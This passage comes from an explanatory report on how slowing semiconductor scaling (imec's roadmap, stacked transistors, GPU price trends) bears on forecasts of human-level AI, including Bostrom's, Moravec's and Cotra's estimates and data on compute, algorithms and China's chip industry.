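| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 3.2 |

Logic density roughly triples in 12 years, or one doubling every seven years. Gate pitch contributes a factor of 1.2 and cell height a factor of 2.6. Gate pitch does not change between A10 and A5.

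The roadmap can also be used to estimate when half-pitch will reach 10 nm. Cell height is measured in tracks, the number of parallel wires that fit across the cell. The "2 nm" cell is 132 nm high and has 6 tracks, which gives the known metal pitch of 22 nm. The same calculation gives 21 nm for A14, which has 5.5 tracks, and 18 nm for A10. Half-pitch would therefore be about 10.5 nm in 2028 and 9 nm in 2030 or 2031. At the pace of the 1994 roadmap, it would have reached 10 nm in 2026 or 2027. The industry will probably pass 10 nm about three years behind that pace, although it entered the 10–20 nm range about three years ahead of it.

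Even these dates may be optimistic, because imec's earlier plans have slipped too. An older slide by Samavedam, in *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, gave the "2 nm" generation a gate pitch of 42 to 45 nm and A10 a metal pitch of 15 to 17 nm. An earlier roadmap had metal-pitch scaling end at 12 to 16 nm in 2030, according to eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling*. The 2026 version moves that range to A3, eight years later, according to alwaysbecurious's *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026).

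Printing at these sizes will rely on EUV machines with a numerical aperture of 0.55, up from 0.33. These machines can resolve a half-pitch of 8 nm in one exposure. The first commercial one passed its acceptance test at Intel in December 2025. imec and Intel expect to use them for the A14 generation, while TSMC plans to manage without them.

#### Stacked transistors

From A7 onwards, most of the planned gain depends on stacking transistors. Logic cells need two types of transistor, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. The two types now sit side by side, but in a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) one sits on top of the other, so the cell can be much shorter with the same gate pitch. Intel's experiments indicate that logic circuits could shrink by 30 to 50%.

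In December 2024 TSMC presented a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, built this way at a gate pitch of 48 nm, the same as in its current products. Making one small circuit is much easier than making a chip with billions of transistors, though. The 2020 IRDS forecast stacked pairs for 2028, but imec now expects them in about 2033.

Stacking makes some existing problems worse. Two layers of transistors give off more heat in the same area, and heat from the lower layer escapes less easily. Contacts to the lower transistor must pass the upper one, which adds resistance. Each added layer also needs its own critical printing steps, and a fault in any of them can ruin the chip. IEEE estimated in its 2023 update that once chipmakers rely on stacking, EUV defects per exposure would have to fall about tenfold with every generation, many times faster than they have been falling.

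## How slower shrinking changed forecasts of machine intelligence, 2000 to 2023

Computers reached the speeds that Bostrom and Moravec had forecast roughly on time, even though clock speeds had stalled and chip features were shrinking more slowly, because supercomputer builders used more processors and graphics processors made parallel arithmetic cheap. Bostrom had allowed ten years for researchers to get such machines, but human-level AI did not follow within that time. Later forecasters therefore focused more on software, budgets and the amount of computation needed to train an AI system.

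### Checking the dates of the 1990s

| Forecast | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: fastest computer does 10^14 operations per second | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom: fastest computer does 10^17 | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec: 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | about 2025, on a graphics card |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10^16 for $4,000 | 2019 | about 250 times too slow in 2019 |

Bostrom added four postscripts to his paper. In 1998 he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered an $85 million computer from IBM that would do 10^13 operations per second in 2000. In 2000 he thought hardware was running slightly ahead of schedule, because IBM expected its Blue Gene computer to pass 10^15 operations per second in about 2005.

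That plan was too optimistic, and no supercomputer passed 10^15 until 2008. But in October 2005 Bostrom reported that a version called Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. The speed of the fastest machine had risen 173-fold in just under eight years, doubling about every 13 months.

Summit, in June 2018, was the first machine above 10^17 operations per second on the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by a standard test. It reached 1.22 × 10^17. The top speed on the list had doubled every 15 months on average since 1997, within the 12 to 18 months that Bostrom had assumed. But the doubling time was lengthening, to about 17 months between 2005 and 2018 and about 20 months from then until November 2024, when El Capitan led the list with 1.7 × 10^18.

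Neither Blue Gene/L nor Summit needed circuits in the 10–20 nm range. Blue Gene/L used 131,072 processors made with 130 nm technology and running at only 0.7 GHz. Most of Summit's speed came from 27,648 graphics processors made with TSMC's "12 nm" process, which had a metal half-pitch of about 32 nm.

Moravec's forecast was about price. In January 2025 NVIDIA, the main maker of graphics processors, launched a card that does about 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Its list price was $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1997 dollars, though that covers only the card, not the rest of the computer. NVIDIA's $1,599 card from 2022 had already passed 10^14 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers that AI programs commonly use.

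Moravec counted ordinary instructions, however, and graphics processors reach their top speed only when thousands of similar calculations run side by side. A desktop processor with 16 cores at 5 GHz, completing four instructions per cycle in each core, does

16 × 5 × 10^9 × 4 = 3.2 × 10^11

instructions per second, about 300 times too few. His date therefore held only because of specialised chips, from which he had expected little.

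Kurzweil's 1999 forecast did not come true for either kind of chip. The $4,000 in his forecast was worth about $6,100 in 2019, enough for six high-end graphics cards with a combined speed of about 8 × 10^13 calculations per second.

Bostrom wrote in 2005 that general AI had apparently seen no dramatic breakthrough, and he did not treat that year's hardware milestone as a sign that AI was close. He also described the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great biological detail. Simulating a whole brain in that much detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, 200 times his upper estimate.

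In March 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. He explained that his paper had set out the case for it arriving in the first third of the century, but had not denied that there was also a case against this.

### How long a slowdown delays the date

The fastest computer of December 1997 was 16 doublings short of Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17 operations per second. Those doublings take 16 years at 12 months each, 24 years at 18 months, and 40 years at 30 months. Slowing from 18 to 30 months therefore delays reaching the estimate by 16 years, from the end of 2021 to the end of 2037.

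A slowdown that starts later delays the forecast date less. If the first ten doublings take a year each and the last six take 30 months each, the total is 25 years, and the date is the end of 2022.

The calculation assumes a fixed budget, a fixed requirement and no better algorithms. If chips double in performance per dollar every *h* years, spending doubles every *s* years, and better algorithms halve the computation needed every *a* years, the growth rates add up:

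years = doublings ÷ (1/*h* + 1/*s* + 1/*a*)

The next table applies this to the same 16 doublings, with illustrative values of two years for both *s* and *a*.

| What improves | Chips double every 18 months | Chips double every 30 months | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 24.0 years | 40.0 years | 16.0 years |
| Chips and spending | 13.7 years | 17.8 years | 4.1 years |
| Chips, spending and algorithms | 9.6 years | 11.4 years | 1.8 years |

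The same slowdown in chips delays the forecast date for machine intelligence by 16 years in one case and less than two in another. A higher computing requirement lengthens the delay, since every factor of 1,000 adds ten doublings.

### Dates for simulating a brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) estimated when a computer could run a detailed copy of a particular human brain. The date depended on how much detail the copy would need, which nobody knew. Participants at a workshop held for the roadmap tended to expect that the copy would need to model the neurons' signals and perhaps some of their chemistry.

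| Level of detail | Operations per second | When a $1 million computer could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Chemical processes within neurons | 10^25 | 2044 |

These dates imply that computing power per dollar doubles about every 13 months. The roadmap did not account for more efficient models, although it gave an example of one. A classic model of a neuron takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simplified model that reproduces many of the same firing patterns takes 13. Hardware improvements would take about seven years to produce the same saving at 13 months per doubling, and about 16 years at 30 months.

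The 2019 date for the simplest level was too early. That year, $1 million spent on graphics cards alone bought about 1.3 × 10^16 operations per second, roughly 1/75 of the 10^18 needed. By 2025 it bought 5 × 10^16. If that figure doubled every 30 months, it would reach 10^18 in about 2035, some 16 years late. Frontier, a US government supercomputer that cost far more than $1 million, passed 10^18 in 2022.

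Anyone emulating a brain also has to map it first. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Checking the traced connections by hand would cost another $7 to $21 billion. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons, so a faster chip alone would not have made emulation possible in 2019.

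### When software is the bottleneck

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) restated the hardware argument of Moravec and others and added a time limit for developing the software. In their version, once computing power exceeding that of a brain is cheap, people will probably develop human-level AI within two decades, and so before 2060.

Slower shrinking directly affects only the premise that computing will become cheap. Suppose brain-equivalent computing becomes cheap in 2030 and programmers then need 20 years of work on such machines. A ten-year hardware delay would move human-level AI from 2050 to 2060. If programmers can do most of the work on less powerful machines and will finish in 2050 anyway, the same delay would not change the date.

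Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) argues that an early transition to machine intelligence would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one, because if the software arrives long after the hardware, computing will be cheap enough for people to run many copies at once.

For example, suppose the hardware for one human-level program becomes affordable in 2030 and the software arrives in 2045. By then, the same money would buy enough hardware to run about 1,000 copies if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, or 64 copies if it doubles every 30 months. In this case, slower shrinking makes the change more gradual without altering when it starts.

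In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon noted that experts disagreed about how long Moore's law would last, but they expected computers to be far more powerful in a few decades even if growth became slower than exponential. In their view, faster hardware would speed up existing methods, let researchers try more designs, and make it possible to learn from enormous collections of data, but it would not produce intelligence on its own.

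They gave no date for brain-equivalent computing and argued only that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, so the end of rising clock speeds did little to weaken their forecast. Their account of how computing helps research also describes later AI better than the idea of a threshold does, because researchers used the extra power for larger experiments and more data.

### How fast computing was getting cheaper

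Forecasters also needed a measured rate for the price of computing, and the rate depended heavily on which operations they counted. In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, estimated how long graphics processors took to become ten times cheaper per unit of computing:

- about 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic
- about 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic
- about 5 years for 16-bit multiply-and-add steps, the main operation in neural networks

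A forecaster who thought computing was still 100 times too expensive would have had to wait 34, 20 or 10 years.

Epoch AI, another research group, later found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, which means a tenfold gain takes a little over eight years. Its comparison with earlier studies includes an estimate as slow as 4.4 years. Prices since then look closer to the 2.5-year figure. From NVIDIA's top consumer card of 2018 to that of 2025, performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose almost fivefold, doubling about every 2.7 years.

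Even this comparison overstates the newer card's advantage. In 2020 NVIDIA changed its design so that each core could do twice as many 32-bit operations, but actual programs sped up by much less.

Comparing chip speeds measured at different numerical precisions exaggerates progress further. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, describes very fast growth in the speed of AI chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that this growth mixes results for 16-bit numbers with results for numbers as short as 4 bits, and finds a rate little more than half as high. Shorter numbers made AI computing cheaper, but chipmakers cannot keep halving their length.

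### How much further chips could improve

In *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021), the writer Veedrac argued against the common expectation that the end of shrinking would also stop the growth of AI. Transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years for five decades, with little deviation. The industry roadmap implied about 10^9 transistors per square millimetre by 2028, roughly 20 times the density of the graphics processors on sale in 2021.

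Veedrac also thought that chipmakers could stack many layers of transistors and that buyers could purchase more chips. Finished wafers cost about $20,000 each, so a $10 billion project could spend $2 billion on 100,000 of them and the rest on other parts. The resulting computer would be far larger than any in use at the time. Veedrac gave no date for human-level AI, because spending could change more over the decade than chips were expected to improve.

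In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac judged the original essay's argument about money correct but its argument about density doubtful. The densest chips had improved by only about 35%, below the old trend, and Veedrac admitted that the essay had underrated the problem of on-chip memory. There had been little news of most of the new memory technologies that looked promising in 2021, and stacked logic was still too speculative to judge.

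Energy use might also have limited the growth of AI computing. One reader gave a 65% chance that chips would do ten times as many operations per unit of energy by 2028, and Veedrac was more pessimistic. The review estimates that efficiency at constant precision has risen about 2.9-fold so far, which would lead to a roughly eightfold rise by 2028.

#### A ceiling for graphics processors

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to calculate where progress would end in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). They used data on 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and built the forecast in three steps:

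1. They tested which properties of a chip best predicted its speed, and settled on transistor size and the number of cores.
2. They extended the trends in both until transistors reached a physical limit, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nm.
3. After that, they let the number of cores grow until each core had as few transistors as it could work with. The lowest number in their data was 600,000.

In the median result, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. The final speed is between 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second on 32-bit numbers and is reached between 2027 and 2035.

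The model's weak point is its measure of transistor size. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used the node name, after checking that it had moved in step with the transistor's smallest dimension. But the "2 nm" class has a half-pitch of about 11 nm, and imec's A7 (0.7 nm) generation, planned for 2033, still has gates 42 nm apart. Node names may therefore reach the model's lower limit almost on schedule even if no wire or gate gets close to that size.

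The speed of NVIDIA's 2025 card is already within the range predicted for the final speed, but this does not test the ceiling, because that range extends to 10^15 operations per second. The ceiling also excludes the special circuits for neural networks, which matter most for AI. With them, NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 does about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

The possible effect on AI forecasts was nevertheless large. The fastest consumer card at the end of 2020 did about 3.6 × 10^13 operations per second, so the ceiling left room for only a 3- to 30-fold increase. Epoch AI contrasts this with Ajeya Cotra's forecast that computing would become about a million times cheaper than in 2020 before levelling off. A chip can get cheaper without getting faster, so the two figures measure different things, but Cotra's forecast implies about 20 doublings, compared with about five for a 30-fold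 increase in speed.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's forecast was the most detailed of the period. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked her in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*. Like Moravec and Bostrom, she used the brain as a guide, but she estimated the total computation needed to train an AI system rather than the speed needed to run one.

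The distinction helps explain why reaching 10^17 operations per second did not settle when machine intelligence would arrive. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, which a computer of that speed could do in about 12 days. A system that needed 10^35 operations would take the same computer 30 billion years.

Cotra did not know how much training human-level AI would need, so she weighted several estimates, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain does while growing up. Another was the computation done by all the brains in humans' evolutionary history. For the others, she assumed a network about as capable as a brain and varied the length of the tasks it had to learn, because longer tasks give less frequent feedback.

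She then forecast how much training companies could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, that spending would rise quickly at first and later reach a limit set by the size of the economy, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing required every two to three years. Her median date was around 2050. At 2.5 years per halving, computing would not become a million times cheaper until about 2070, so her limit on how far prices could fall had little effect on the median.

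#### What went wrong with the date

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's forecast with later data. She had been close on spending and the price of computing. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it turned out to be about 200%. Her main source had measured progress on an image-recognition task that was already easy, and she had lowered the rate it found. She had warned that she had researched this part of the model least.

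Effective computing, which counts both more computation and better use of it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the required growth at about twelve orders of magnitude, which we can use to estimate the effect of chip prices. Halving the price every 2.5 years contributes a factor of 1.32 a year, and the last two columns show the results without that factor.

| Yearly growth in effective computing | Years for a 10^12-fold increase | Years if chip prices stop falling | Delay |
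|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (forecast) | 21.6 | 27.5 | 6 years |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 11.7 | 13.2 | 1.5 years |

At the measured rate, the result would have come less than two years later even if chips had stopped getting cheaper entirely. The calculation assumes that spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, which becomes less realistic each year.

Cotra changed her own estimate to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which shifted the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer figures for computing and algorithms into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. None of these changes required chips to shrink faster than Cotra had assumed.

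#### Objections to the method

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model did little more than assume Moore's law would continue, since computing power would then eventually grow enough to satisfy any anchor. Alexander replied that the model was still useful because it calculated a date from that assumption. He agreed more broadly that a complicated model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, though the decisive one here was the estimate of algorithmic progress, not Moore's law. Hobbhahn had also objected that Cotra used single values for the rates at which prices and algorithms improve, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

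David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in *Open Thread 422*, questioned Cotra's starting assumption that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. Cotra had based this figure partly on comparisons of other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Most of those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But at Cotra's own rate of 30% a year, algorithms improve about 190-fold in 20 years, so an estimate made without regard to the date could be wrong by almost as much as the gap itself.

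Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected using biological quantities to forecast when AI would arrive. As Alexander summarises the argument, researchers were likely to find a new method that changed how much computation AI needed, and a model of steady algorithmic progress could not capture such a change. If existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, someone would probably discover better ones before then.

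Alexander thinks that no such break had occurred by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date than Cotra's. Other commentators think the "reasoning" models introduced in 2024, which compute for longer before they answer, are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Do slower chips delay machine intelligence?

The case that they do starts from cost. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* writes the computation available for training as a product:

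computation = training time × number of cores × peak speed of each core × share of that speed actually used

If the speed per core stops rising, a developer has to train for longer, buy more cores or use them better. Buying more cores raises the total cost unless the price per core falls, and according to Asterisk, transistor density at the best available price stopped improving more than a decade ago. The newest chips are denser, but customers pay more for the extra density.

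The opposite view is that software or spending determines when human-level AI arrives. Computers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005 and Bostrom's upper estimate in 2018, but no one had the software for human-level AI in either year. Developers could also raise their budgets much faster than chips improved, which Veedrac had expected but Bostrom and Moravec had not.

The two views can both be right at different times. While budgets are small compared with the economy, spending can grow fast enough to hide a slowdown in chips. Once AI takes a fixed share of the economy, spending grows at perhaps 3% a year, and any further gain has to come from cheaper chips or better algorithms. A further thousandfold increase in effective computing would then take:

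| Algorithmic progress | Chip prices halve every 2.5 years | Chip prices stop falling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 12 years | 24 years |
| 200% a year | 5 years | 6 years |

If chips stop getting cheaper, the wait for machine intelligence doubles when algorithms improve slowly, but grows by about a year when they improve quickly. The second estimate assumes that researchers can keep finding better algorithms without needing ever more computing power for their experiments.

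## AI progress while shrinking slowed, 2012 to 2026

Between 2012 and 2025, the amount of computation in the largest AI training runs grew about a billion-fold. The number of transistors per square millimetre on graphics chips grew only about 17-fold in that time. Developers made up most of the difference by buying more chips, using chips designed for neural networks and training for longer. Better algorithms also got more out of each operation.

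In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues in Toronto used two NVIDIA graphics cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success drew researchers to neural networks. Training took about 5 × 10^17 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 language model, took about 5 × 10^26. This billion-fold increase over 13 years works out to about fivefold a year, the same rate Epoch AI estimates for leading language models since 2020. It equals 30 doublings, about four of which came from denser chips.

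### Larger budgets and more chips

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. When annualized, the quarterly figure is about 92 times the 2023 total, an increase of about 6.5 doublings. Anthropic's spending grows about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

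Cheaper chips alone would have taken much longer to produce the same increase. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months. Performance therefore grew 2.5-fold a year and cost 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance as the year before (2.5 ÷ 1.9). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, and 6.5 doublings take about 16 years.

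This growth in performance came from both more chips and better chips. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, in the newsletter Superintelligence, summarises Epoch AI's finding that the number of chips in a leading system grew 1.6-fold a year. Doubling every 9 months means growing about 2.5-fold a year, so performance per chip also grew about 1.6-fold a year.

Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total in January 2026 as equal to 15 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, released in 2022. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months on average. It rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents in August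 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025.

### An accelerator of 2016 and one of 2025

An accelerator is a chip that speeds up one kind of work, here the arithmetic of neural networks. The table compares NVIDIA's P100 with its B200, using the company's specifications and approximate values for the B200's area and clock speed.

| | P100 (2016) | B200 (2025) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | "16 nm" | "4NP", a version of "5 nm" | – |
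| Metal half-pitch | about 32 nm | about 14 nm | 0.44 |
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 208 billion | 13.6 |
| Silicon area | 610 mm² | 1,600 mm², on two chips | 2.6 |
| Transistors per mm² | 25 million | 130 million | 5.2 |
| Clock speed | 1.48 GHz | 1.85 GHz | 1.25 |
| Operations per second, 16-bit numbers | 2.1 × 10^13 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 106 |
| Operations per second, shortest numbers | 2.1 × 10^13 (16-bit) | 9 × 10^15 (4-bit) | 425 |
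| Power | 300 W | 1,000 W | 3.3 |
| Data read from memory per second | 0.73 TB | 8 TB | 11 |

The 425-fold gain in speed is the product of five factors:

5.2 (density) × 2.6 (area) × 1.25 (clock) × 6.3 (design) × 4 (shorter numbers) ≈ 425

The design factor is what remains of the 16-bit gain after the first three factors. On average, each transistor contributes 6.3 times as many operations per clock cycle. Most of this increase comes from circuits for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. An ordinary processor core fetches an instruction and a few numbers for each step. A matrix unit takes two small blocks of numbers, such as 4 × 4 grids, and performs all 64 multiply-and-add steps at once, so less of the chip has to handle instructions and move data.

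NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 isolates this effect because its transistors were packed almost exactly as densely as the P100's. The V100 had 1.4 times as many transistors and did 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, nearly six times the P100's speed, at the same power.

Shorter numbers help because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, and they also take up less memory. But they introduce more rounding error, which developers have to keep from spoiling the result. Epoch AI found that past formats took three to four years to become widespread. Only programs that work with 4-bit numbers get the fourfold gain, and many training runs still use longer ones.

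Density supplied 2.4 of the 8.7 doublings in speed. An accelerator with the B200's design and area but the transistor density of 2016 would still have been about 80 times as fast as the P100. An AI developer would have needed about five of them to replace one B200. With training computation growing fivefold a year, that difference is about one year's growth, provided the developer could get the extra chips and electricity.

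### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better software as software that reaches the same capability with less computation. Capability is hard to compare over several years, because models soon get nearly full marks on any test. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and tests on one scale. Their method estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each test, so that

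expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so a result that takes 10^26 operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 the next. That rate is twice the one Alexander used in his review of Cotra's forecast, and much faster than any of the gains in hardware.

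| Source of growth | Yearly factor | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 3 (OpenAI), 4 (Anthropic) | latest rates, November 2026 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | leading AI supercomputers |
| Design for matrix arithmetic | 1.23 | P100 to B200, nine years |
| Transistor density | 1.20 | P100 to B200 |
| Shorter numbers | 1.17 | P100 to B200 |
| Silicon area per accelerator | 1.11 | P100 to B200 |
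| Algorithms | 6 | models of equal capability |

Multiplying all the rows would count some growth twice, since spending pays for the additional chips.

#### Do better algorithms depend on more computing?

Some improvements increase efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. To get the same result, the Transformer needed about a sixth as much computation as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and a 28th as much at 10^17. Its advantage roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in computation. The researchers extrapolated a 91-fold advantage at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017.

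If developers had only had small computers, the switch to Transformers would have looked like a much smaller advance. Slower growth in computing power also reduces the benefit of algorithms that work best at large scale. The delay calculations in earlier sections treat chips and algorithms as independent, so they probably underestimate the delay caused by slower chip progress.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They used up to 10^19 operations and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

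The combined factor is about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year, far below sixfold. The experiment used small models and public methods, and it left out everything developers do after the first stage of training. Patel and Han also think efficiency understates the value of work on model design. Much of that work kept large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, which let developers use more chips.

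### Loss and capability in 2026

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems or giving useful answers. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better.

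In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss (log-perplexity) of the company's models on its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026. With natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token, e^(−loss), rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

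Ajeya Cotra now works at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models. In this fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Smaller transistors can't explain such a sudden change, since NVIDIA didn't begin shipping the successor to the B200's generation until later in 2026. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser degree to AI systems that help with research. He thinks AI could find many fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027.

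In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If so, the curve is steep partly because OpenAI was catching up, and the steep rise need not continue.

The measurement may also exaggerate the bend, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a model that predicts longer tokens tends to have a higher loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but agrees that it is possible.

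#### Gains after pretraining

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of capability. The Chinese news site ITHome gives the figures:

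| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI's progress in these years therefore came mainly from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason at length before answering.

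Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found something similar in models that anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast (uncertainty range 35 to 75%) as it did among the best downloadable models overall. He was not sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

#### Computing for experiments

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models of 2026, including some of the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Outsiders had usually overestimated the training compute of Claude models.

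But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may try thousands of ideas in small training runs before it uses a few of them in a finished model. The finished model can need little computation even if finding the method took a great deal. The figures for single training runs leave out those experiments, so they do not show how fast algorithms would improve with less hardware.

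AI systems are making this question more important, because they can propose and run experiments themselves. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to ITHome, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects that progress could keep speeding up even without much larger training runs. But if automated researchers are plentiful, the chips they run on and use to test their ideas may become the scarcer resource.

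### China's slower factories

China is a partial test of how slower shrinking affects AI. Export rules keep EUV machines out of the country, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to print fine lines in repeated passes with 193 nm light. SMIC began making "7 nm" chips in about 2022, four years after TSMC. In December 2025 TechInsights identified a denser SMIC process in a Huawei phone chip, but judged it well short of the "5 nm" processes that TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020. By that comparison, Chinese factories were more than five years behind.

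China's largest computing sites are less far behind. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months, and

7 months × log₂(1 ÷ 0.07) ≈ 27 months

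so a site of Horinger's size would have held the record a little over two years earlier. Epoch AI explains the gap by the small number of chips that Huawei makes and their lower energy efficiency. China has plenty of electricity.

China is more than five years behind in chip manufacturing and about two years behind in the size of its largest sites, but its best AI models are only months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers can make up for coarser features by using more chips and electricity, and they publish many efficiency improvements of their own.

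It is hard to tell how much of this success depends on Chinese chips. In December 2026 the AI company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is good evidence that the chips can run a finished model for many users. Training a model is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

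Chinese companies have also used NVIDIA chips in data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for many such arrangements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Other chips reach China illegally. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the US Senate in December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing NVIDIA chips, PBS News reported.

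Developers can also save computation by distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. A Chinese company that learns from American models benefits indirectly from the computers that trained them. Its models could stay only a few months behind for years even if it could not have reached the same level alone.

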